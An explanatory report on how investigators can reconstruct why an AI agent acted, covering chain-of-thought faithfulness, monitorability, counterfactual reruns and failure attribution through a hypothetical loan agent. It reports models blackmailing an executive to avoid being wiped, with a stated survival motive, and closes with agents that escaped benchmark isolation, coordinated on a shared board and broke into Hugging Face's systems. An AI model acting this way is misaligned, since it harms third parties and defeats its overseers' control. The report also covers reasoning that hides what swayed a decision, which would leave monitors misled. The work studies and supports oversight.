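Companies that sell access to closed models usually return less than the full reasoning, such as the summary and encrypted block that OpenAI sends to Codex. According to their 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic had a similar arrangement for its Claude 4 models, and Google offered summaries of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full text. These policies can change from one model to the next, as Anthropic had returned the full reasoning of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

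| What the bank receives | Example | What its log can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | An open-weight model on the bank's own servers | Every word the model wrote before acting |
| Summary and encrypted block | OpenAI's models in Codex | A short paraphrase, and a block that the bank can store but not read |
| Final message and tool calls only | A harness that discards the reasoning | Nothing from step 6 |

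A summary can omit the detail that explains a decision. Suppose the full text at step 6 had mentioned the layoffs page, and the summary read "Reviewed the applicant's finances and decided to refuse". The summary would be accurate, but it would fit a refusal based on the layoffs, the missed payment or the postcode equally well. The encrypted block might show which reason applied, but the bank would need the supplier's help to read it.

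The agent's final message is no substitute for its reasoning. Young examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed misleading hints he had added to multiple-choice questions. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained a word connected with the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers.

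These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Young's search terms included ordinary words such as "source", "previously" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Young points out that the search also missed paraphrases. Even so, a bank that kept only the final message would lose many of the clues in the full text.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

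A language model produces each token by converting the text so far into numbers and passing them through a stack of layers that transform them. Only the resulting token becomes text, so even a transcript that contains every word doesn't record the computation inside the layers.

A model can work out only so much in one pass through its layers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls this limit the model's depth and compares the chain of thought to the notes a person makes while solving a hard maths problem. The model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues from there. On a hard problem, much of the reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. An easy problem may fit into a single pass, in which case the model doesn't need to write anything down to solve it.

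The loan decision looks easy in this sense. It takes almost no work to compare 31% with 40%, or to form a bad impression of an applicant from a postcode or a page about layoffs. The model could have been heading for a refusal before it began writing step 6. Young cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who examined models' internal activity and found that models often commit to an answer early and then go on generating reasoning. Some of the later text may therefore come after the decision, though that doesn't make it irrelevant.

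Some newer models, called looped transformers or models with recurrent depth, do more computation before writing each token by running through the same layers more than once. The intermediate rounds produce no text. Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model that runs through its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of computation. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs through 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

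In September 2026 *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks the report is very probably right but points out that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the design. He quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can do at most about twice as many steps of computation per token as GPT-4 could. Astra also still writes out a chain of thought. Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique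 and taking it further.

Models can also get better at silent reasoning without any change of design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models could do more without writing out their reasoning if they had lower perplexity before fine-tuning, meaning that they predicted ordinary text better. Models with some architectural changes could also do more. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data instead gave models more control over what their reasoning text contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about perplexity and asks all the leading developers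 to publish how perplexity relates to silent reasoning in their own models.

Step 6 can therefore become weaker evidence even if the bank's logging stays the same. If the bank replaced the loan agent's model with a more capable one, the log might contain the same kind of sentence as before but leave out more of the work behind the decision.

### How a hint test works

Even where a model does reason in its text, the text may leave out what swayed it. Researchers usually test this by planting an influence themselves, so that they know what a faithful account would have to mention. The test has four steps:

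1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those runs acknowledge the hint in the reasoning.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

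If a model switches its answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, its acknowledgment rate is 25%. Comparing the runs provides evidence that the hint made a difference, which a log of one run cannot provide. Chance can also make a model switch, so the hint may not have caused the switch in a few of the runs that researchers keep.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how the method developed. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that features such as a suggested answer could change models' conclusions without appearing in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning text. They cut the text short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to hints and tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced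 the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so longer reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced it.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions and the same six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The share of influential hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged only 35.5% of the influential hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, and 53.9% of those that appealed to an authority such as a professor.

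The figures also depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The 53.9% comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. When Young searched nearly the same set of cases for words such as "professor" and "expert", he found at least one in the reasoning 97.5% of the time. Reasoning can easily mention the professor without acknowledging that the professor's opinion decided the answer, and a reader who wants to know why the model chose B needs that acknowledgement. Young also reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A bank therefore has reason to be wary of a supplier who quotes a single faithfulness score.

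Models may also be selective about which influences they mention. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This suggests that a model may be least likely to report an influence that looks like ordinary, useful information, as much of what a loan agent reads does.

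These tests all used exam questions or puzzles with planted hints, and none involved an agent making a decision about a person. The bank's case is closer to the loan decisions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, where the written reasoning omitted that the applicant's English had influenced the decision.

### Influences that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. An agent instead gets much of its information from tools, and often has to draw its own conclusions from it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether these differences affect how often the reasoning mentions the hint in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026).

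They wrote scenarios in which a model's answer might lean toward what the user would like to hear. One concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was information about the user, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. For each form, the researchers used the same text in both places. With five kinds of preference, five kinds of source and 20 scenarios for each preference, they had 5,000 samples with a cue and 100 without. They gave these to 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

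Their standard was stricter than a mention. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. They then calculated how often a model followed the cue without recording any such decision:

unrecorded influence = F × (1 − R)

F is the share of answers that follow the cue, and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning includes the decision to follow it. If F is 50% and R is 60%, the cue's influence goes unrecorded in 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%, of all answers.

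All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool rather than the user, and when they had to infer the preference rather than read it in the cue. The drop in R between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, two of the largest models, it was 24.7% of answers when the cue was raw material from a tool and the model was on its lower effort setting.

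Difficulty understanding the raw material does not seem to be the whole explanation. Eleven of the models took a separate test that only required them to identify the preference, and each got it right more than 80% of the time. Among cues they had rated about equally clear, the models still recorded the decision more often for the plain summaries.

A bank might try to fix this by telling its agent to name every source and state how each one affected the answer. When Gema and colleagues tried an instruction of this kind, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of those seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about cues from the user. Higher reasoning effort settings reduced unrecorded influence in both GPT-OSS models but had little consistent effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro or Inkling.

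The study has some weaknesses as evidence about agents. The researchers wrote the tool call and gave the model its result, so no model chose what to look up or worked through a long task. Two language models judged the reasoning, and they found the same overall pattern but often differed on the exact rates.

Each scenario had two sides, so an answer could match the cue by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the same model took a firm position without any cue, but some coincidences probably remain. If tool results influenced the models less than the user did, a larger share of the matches for tool results would be coincidences, and the reasoning would be accurate in those cases even though it did not mention the cue. This could explain part of the gap, but it is less likely to explain all of it, because the gap appeared in every model, including those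 that followed cues readily.

### The case for relying on the reasoning

Record-keeping may not need written reasoning to be perfectly faithful. A manager can often tell from an employee's notes that the employee was cheating, even if the notes leave out a good deal. Similarly, a model's record is monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to predict a stated property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues at organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute call reasoning in human language a "unique opportunity" for safety. They acknowledge that monitoring it will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other methods.

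METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be informative even when it fails tests of faithfulness. The argument rests on the limit to what a model can do in one pass:

1. A model can do only a limited amount of work without writing anything down.
2. Some tasks need more work than that.
3. To do such a task, the model has to write intermediate results and read them back.
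4. Those results have to carry information about the task, or they would be of no use to the model.
5. A reader can therefore learn from them how the model did the task, including whether it did something improper.

On this view, the usual hint tests are misleading. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without working anything out, so its failure to mention the suggestion is weak evidence of what it would write while planning a complicated fraud. Gema and colleagues accept that this limits their own findings, since a model may not need extended reasoning to adapt an answer to someone's politics.

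Good evidence for METR's position comes from tasks that take several steps. Gema and colleagues describe a 2026 test by Thaman in which agents using tools had opportunities to cheat. The clues to how to cheat were in files that the agents found, not in the user's message. In 72% of the episodes in which an agent cheated, its reasoning included an explicit rationale for it.

OpenAI also concludes, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. The underlying study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to read other models' records and look for particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers scored it by multiplying the share of cases with the behaviour that it caught by the share of cases without it that it correctly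 cleared. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, while one that flagged everything would score zero. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of the test data and the scoring code, so other organisations can run similar tests on models whose reasoning they can read.

METR's argument is a strong case for keeping the full chain of thought for investigations of serious misconduct by an agent. It is weaker for the loan refusal because its fourth step applies only when the model needs the text, and a model can be biased against applicants from certain postcodes without writing anything down.

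A monitoring test by Gema and colleagues supports this distinction. They asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to score how far each answer was tailored to the user. They then measured how often it gave a higher score to an answer that had followed a cue than to one that had not, where 50% is chance. With access to the reasoning, it did so 71% to 73% of the time. The reasoning improved this result by one to two percentage points for cues in the user's message, and by an amount too small to distinguish from zero for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points from the reasoning in every condition, so the reasoning did contain some useful information. But it helped far less than a bank might expect from OpenAI's results on misbehaviour.

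Monitorability also varies between models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can increase monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing reasoning that carries more information about its output. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, after other training had made their reasoning less informative.

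That method might help investigators catch harmful outputs, but it does not directly address the applicant's question. Written reasoning can help a reader predict an output without identifying its cause. Step 6 ends with the word "Refuse", so a reader can predict step 7 with near certainty and still not know whether the postcode mattered.

### What "Income appears unstable" proves

If the bank has the complete text of step 6 rather than a summary, it can establish some things without trusting the model. The words came before the refusal, unlike a self-report the next day, and they were part of the text from which the model generated the refusal. The bank can also check the first sentence, about the debt ratio, against the calculator's result and the credit policy. That sentence is correct, so the bank can rule out that the model misread the 31% as a breach of the limit and said so.

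The second sentence shows that the model produced a consideration against lending that a loan officer might also have raised. The sentence may also have helped cause the refusal, because once "Income appears unstable" was in the context, it could have made "Refuse" a more likely continuation, whatever had led the model to write it. Researchers can test this by changing the sentence and letting the model continue from there.

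But the sentence does not identify the evidence behind it, which could be the layoffs page, the missed payment or the postcode. All three reached the model through its tools, and none states that the applicant's income is unstable, so the model had to infer that. Gema and colleagues found that reasoning was least likely to record an influence under these conditions.

The bank may be tempted to treat the silence about the postcode as evidence that the postcode played no part. How much the silence is worth depends on how often the model would have mentioned the postcode if it had mattered. Suppose that, before reading step 6, an investigator puts the chance that the postcode influenced the refusal at 20%. Let m be the probability that the reasoning would mention an influential postcode, and assume that the model never cites a postcode that had no influence. After reading a text that does not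 mention it, the investigator should revise the chance to:

0.2 × (1 − m) ÷ [0.2 × (1 − m) + 0.8]

| Probability of mentioning an influential postcode (m) | Chance that the postcode mattered, given silence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 15.8% |

The top row is close to the best rate that Young measured, and the bottom row is close to the rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the agent's written reasoning disclosed influences at the top rate, the absence of the postcode would be strong evidence that it didn't affect the decision, but at the bottom rate its absence would hardly change the investigator's mind. The bank does not know which row describes its agent, because those rates come from exam questions, and a postcode on a loan application is a different kind of influence.

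A mention of the postcode in the written reasoning would be more informative than its absence. If step 6 had read "The applicant's postcode suggests a poor area. Refuse", the bank would have good reason to investigate at once and to look for the same pattern in other refusals. It still would not have proof that the postcode affected the decision, since models can mention a fact that made no difference to the outcome. The text is therefore more useful for raising suspicions about a decision than for dispelling them, which is a reason to keep it even though it cannot settle why the model acted.

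A decision that looks right is also weak evidence that the written reasoning is faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured whether each step of a model's reasoning depended on the earlier steps that appeared to support it. On mathematical problems and questions that require several inferences, unfaithful reasoning had only a weak or inconsistent connection with wrong answers. Even if the applicant loses their job next month, that will not show that the agent refused the loan because of the layoffs.

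The GDPR and the US rules on adverse-action notices both call for the bank to tell the applicant the actual grounds for a refusal. Step 6 contains a plausible reason, but the model might have written it whichever of the three facts had influenced it. Before the bank tells the applicant that the reason was unstable income, it needs to find out whether the agent would still have refused without the layoffs page.

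## Rerunning a decision to find its causes

The bank has to rerun its agent to find out whether the agent would have refused the loan without the layoffs page. A replay repeats the run unchanged to see whether the same thing happens. A counterfactual rerun starts from a recorded point, changes one factor and lets the agent continue.

Only the counterfactual rerun tests a cause. A perfect replay would show that the record is complete enough to recreate the refusal, but it would not show which factor caused it, because the layoffs page, the postcode and the missed payment would all be present again. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a claim about why an agent acted needs a counterfactual rerun or a method validated against such reruns. They also want an unchanged rerun as a control, to measure how closely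 the recreated situation matches the original.

### What a rerun needs from the record

Replays and counterfactual reruns need the same material.

| What the bank must keep | Why a rerun of the loan decision needs it |
|---|---|
| Full context | The model must receive the same policy, form and credit file, including any hidden system message |
| Stored tool results | The news site may have changed or removed the page about layoffs |
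| Exact model version | Another version may weigh the same facts differently |
| Sampling settings | The temperature and seed control how chance enters the output |
| Harness version | A newer harness may add instructions or condense the context differently |

The loan refusal is fairly easy to rerun because steps 6 and 7 came from one pass of the loop. The bank can rebuild the context from just before step 6 and replace the decision system with a stand-in, so that the reruns do not submit real refusals. Starting earlier is harder. If the bank changed the postcode on the form and restarted from step 2, the agent might run a new web search whose result is not in the log. But restarting there would also capture any effect of the postcode on what evidence the agent looked for, whereas changing it just before step 6 measures only its effect on how the model used the evidence it had.

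Tools can depend on details that no log entry contains. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original output, database changes and test results. When the researchers also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings, 25 first differed in a detail about when a login expired, and at least 24 of those runs still ended with the same database changes and test results. But no model took part in these replays, and a live agent might have reacted to the different text.

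Reruns can also agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the random number generator's position, and adding it removed every difference. An investigator therefore has to compare the reruns with the original log.

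### Why identical requests can get different answers

The same context often produces different text, even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the token it scores as most likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from September 2025, describes sending Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

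The differences start with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions inside the model. Other customers' requests can therefore slightly change the scores a model gives to possible tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may choose a different one, which changes the text it uses to generate every later token.

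Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting three operations so that the order of additions stays the same for any batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the change made the software slower. A test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later work has reduced the slowdown. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, got it down to about 34%. *BlockLock* (November 2026) keeps the batch size and layout fixed so that standard software gives repeatable results, although it does not guarantee the same result at a different batch size.

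Few companies use these methods for ordinary traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that in one test, adding a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. It suggests that such slowdowns may be why repeatable inference is mostly used for debugging and verification. If the loan agent's model originally ran on an ordinary shared server, switching to a repeatable setup afterwards would make the reruns match each other, but not necessarily the original run.

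The bank can still measure causes without an exact replay by running each version of the decision many times and comparing how often the agent refuses. For this purpose, Pakhomov and Nijkamp require only that unchanged reruns behave like the original system on average, within a margin the investigator sets in advance.

### When the model is no longer available

A rerun also needs the model itself. *Model deprecations* says that Anthropic retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to them as a result. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

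Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment makes a later rerun possible in principle but does not entitle customers to one. The company says only that it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep its own copy, but one that rents its model depends on the supplier to keep the old version. Rerunning the application on a newer model would show how that model treats the applicant. This could help with a fresh decision, but it would be poor evidence of why the old model refused the application.

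### Measuring the effect of one factor

The effect of a factor is the difference between two frequencies:

effect = share of reruns that end in refusal with the factor − share that end in refusal without it

Suppose the bank still has access to the model and reruns the decision 100 times for each version, starting just before step 6. The counts are invented.

| Version | Refusals in 100 reruns | Effect of the factor | Approximate 95% interval |
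|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 82 | | |
| Without the layoffs page | 31 | 0.82 − 0.31 = 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.63 |
| With another postcode | 79 | 0.82 − 0.79 = 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

The intervals allow for chance in the reruns. If p and q are the two shares and each comes from 100 reruns, the margin on either side is about:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/100 + q(1 − q)/100]

This gives a margin of 0.12 for the layoffs page and 0.11 for the postcode. The page clearly made a refusal more likely. The postcode result is inconclusive because it is compatible with both no effect and an increase of 14 percentage points, which a regulator would care about. To reduce the margin to 0.02, the bank would need about 3,000 reruns of each version. It should also try several postcodes, since a single replacement might resemble the original.

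Removing the page takes out the news about layoffs, but it also shortens the context. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's controls include substituting harmless text of the same length, so the bank could swap in a page about the employer's new office. It should put that page in the tool result, where the original was, because the position of text can also affect how a model responds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which moving the same wrong claim between a model's own reasoning and a message from a user or tool changed the models' correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

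### Factors that hide one another

The postcode comparison can mislead because the layoffs page was present in both versions and may have caused most refusals by itself. Suppose the bank also reruns the decision with another postcode and without the page, and the agent refuses 12 times in 100.

| | Refusals with the original postcode | Refusals with another postcode | Effect of the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
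| With the layoffs page | 82 | 79 | 0.03 |
| Without the layoffs page | 31 | 12 | 0.19 |

The postcode would then have made little difference for this applicant but a considerable difference for a similar applicant whose employer had not been in the news. A bank that tested only the recorded case would miss this effect. Testing every combination of the page, the postcode and the missed payment would take 800 reruns.

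The opposite error occurs when two factors produce an outcome only in combination, because each then seems fully responsible and their separate effects add up to more than the total. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this with the Shapley value, which averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. In the loan example, the page's Shapley value is 0.59 (the average of 0.51 and 0.67) and the postcode's is 0.11 (the average of 0.03 and 0.19), which together make up the whole difference of 0.70 between the first and last counts. When Shah tested the method on an artificial run in which two steps jointly caused a failure, the steps' values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to equal shares of the true total of 0.91. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases. The full table is more informative for the bank, because the postcode's average of 0.11 describes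 neither kind of applicant.

### What the counts say about the original run

Even a precisely measured effect describes only how the agent tends to act. The agent approved the loan in 18 of the 100 unchanged reruns, so chance played some part in the original refusal. Nobody can repeat that run with a different context and the same chance events. Reusing the same random numbers would come closest, but Shah notes that this is hard once the contexts differ.

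The counts do limit the chance that the original refusal depended on the layoffs page. If 100 sets of chance events each played out once with the page and once without it, the agent would refuse in 82 sets with the page and in 31 without it. If all 31 are among the 82, the other 51 refusals depended on the page. The overlap could be as small as 13 sets, in which case 69 of the 82 refusals depended on it. Leaving aside sampling error, the chance that the original refusal depended on the page is therefore between 62% and 84%.

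On these figures, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that the agent would probably have approved the loan if it had not found the news about layoffs. To show that the model was responding to the threat to the applicant's income, the bank would need another set of reruns in which the applicant has a secure new job.

### Rerunning the written reasoning

The bank can also test whether the sentence "Income appears unstable" contributed to the refusal, using a method from *Thought Anchors* by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025). They cut a model's reasoning just before a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and selected the continuations that began with a sentence of a different meaning. They then compared the final answers from those continuations with the answers the model reached when the original sentence stayed in place. In 20 solutions to maths problems from one 14-billion-parameter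 model, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work affected the answer more than sentences that did calculations.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a decision. In their test scenario, a model working as a company's assistant learns from emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning may include an apparent motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In 20 blackmail runs from each of four models, removing such statements and anything similar later in the text had almost no effect on the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers do not treat this as proof that self-preservation plays no part inside the models.

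They also found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail usually had little effect, as did sentences copied from other runs. Replacements that the model generated at the same point in the reasoning had much larger effects. The bank should therefore let its model produce alternatives to "Income appears unstable" instead of writing them by hand.

Another of their experiments is closer to the loan example. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, screened résumés for an IT job under names suggesting different genders and ethnic groups. Models almost never mention such biases in their reasoning, but the name affected which arguments the model wrote down. In the comparison between Black women and White men, the presence or absence of different kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was statistically significant for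 only five of the eight résumés. A postcode could similarly make the model more likely to write that income appears unstable. The bank could check for this by counting how often that sentence appears with each postcode.

These methods need the full reasoning text and the ability to restart the model partway through it, which a supplier of a closed model may not allow. They can also require many reruns. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence in one of them would take about 14,400 reruns, compared with about 300 for the three sentences in step 6.

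### Finding the step that caused a failure

In a longer run, an investigator has to decide which step to test. Researchers call this failure attribution. Much of their work uses Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which experts marked the agent and the step responsible. The best automated method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

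Newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the shorter runs (nine steps on average). Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the longer runs (29 steps on average), with 39.3%. All the scores for the longer runs are multiples of one twenty-eighth, which suggests that there were only 28 of them and that Opus 4.8 beat its closest rivals by a single run. Finding the approximate step is easier than finding the exact one. *FALAT* (2026), a method that traces how steps depend on one another, found the exact step in 29.1% of the longer runs and came within five steps in 53.4%.

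Better records make it easier to find the cause of a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, tested a method for doing this on 220 failures. The method identified the right step in 30% of them, but in only 17% when the researchers withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun parts of the failed run raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

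Some failures are not caused by any single step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, could confirm by replay that a particular action had made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early. Always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data, so a method can score highly without identifying why the agent failed.

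*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a diagnosis by whether it leads to a repair, so it doesn't need human labels. A model reads a failed run in a simulated back office and replaces one action, and the original agent then continues from that point five times. Because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help, the researchers subtract the success rate of five continuations that keep the original action. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. A successful repair identifies a point where the outcome could still change, but that point may come after the mistake that caused the failure.

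These benchmarks have a correct outcome, but a loan refusal may or may not be justified. Shah proposes a rule that doesn't require a correct outcome, which is to find the latest step at which letting the agent decide again still changes the result. In the loan example that is step 6, since 18 of the 100 unchanged reruns ended in approval.

### Looking inside the model

An investigator with the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. The bank would not have to log these, because it could recompute them almost exactly by running the same model on the saved context.

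Researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a model's activations. When Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 7B to name the failing step in the shorter Who&When runs, it was right at most 14.3% of the time, but a probe of its activations was right 47.6% of the time. The activations apparently contained information that the model did not use in its answer. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that located the step and the parts that wrote the answer raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%.

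A probe can therefore show that a model's activations contain the applicant's postcode without showing that the postcode affected the refusal. The evidence for probes is also mixed. The seven models that Zheng and colleagues probed were all small, and *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that raw activations did little to separate the step that caused a failure from other steps.

Changing the computation gives better evidence of a cause. Bogdan and colleagues blocked a model from attending to one sentence of its reasoning and measured how much this altered each later sentence. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), partly because blocking measures direct effects and resampling also includes indirect ones. A bank could also block attention to the postcode, but replacing the postcode in the context is simpler and does not require access to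 the model's weights.

### Whether logging rules make reruns possible

Under a broad reading of Article 12 of the AI Act, the bank would have most of the text it needs for a rerun, along with a record of which model and harness versions it used. But none of Article 12, Regulation B and Colorado's law specifically mentions sampling settings. More importantly, none of them requires anyone to keep the old model available, so a bank could comply with all three and still be unable to rerun any of its decisions.

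The AI Act's limit on altering a system after a serious incident might help, as might a supplier's duty to cooperate, but neither guarantees that a bank can still use a retired model when an applicant complains a year later. Saving complete contexts also means storing a lot of personal data, which privacy law may restrict.

The bank would need a contract that lets it rerun decisions, for example by requiring its supplier to keep each model version available for as long as applicants can challenge a decision. Otherwise, it could rerun disputed refusals and a sample of the rest while the model is still in service, and keep the counts with the log.

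## What investigators could reconstruct after the Hugging Face attack

The hypothetical bank loan refusal took seven steps, and one person could read the whole record in a few minutes. The Hugging Face attack by agents at OpenAI in July 2026 was far larger and more serious, and outside investigators received over a thousand transcripts with the full reasoning text. Few people who have to explain an agent's conduct will have such detailed records, so the case shows how far reconstruction can go when the evidence is good.

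### The incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but on 8 July some of them found they could exchange messages through a shared internal system. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they gained access to parts of its production systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved and announced this the next day. Most of the agents ran on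 an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The evidence and its gaps

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts containing raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They also interviewed OpenAI researchers and used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

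For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set by simply searching for agents that had used the board.

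In the fuller set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that posted them, and six more to an agent but not to a specific action. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could measure how much was missing only because the board and the transcripts had recorded the same activity separately.

Some transcripts ended before the agent stopped working, and others lost a section when the agent's computing environment reset. A small share of the agents' communication also happened outside the main board.

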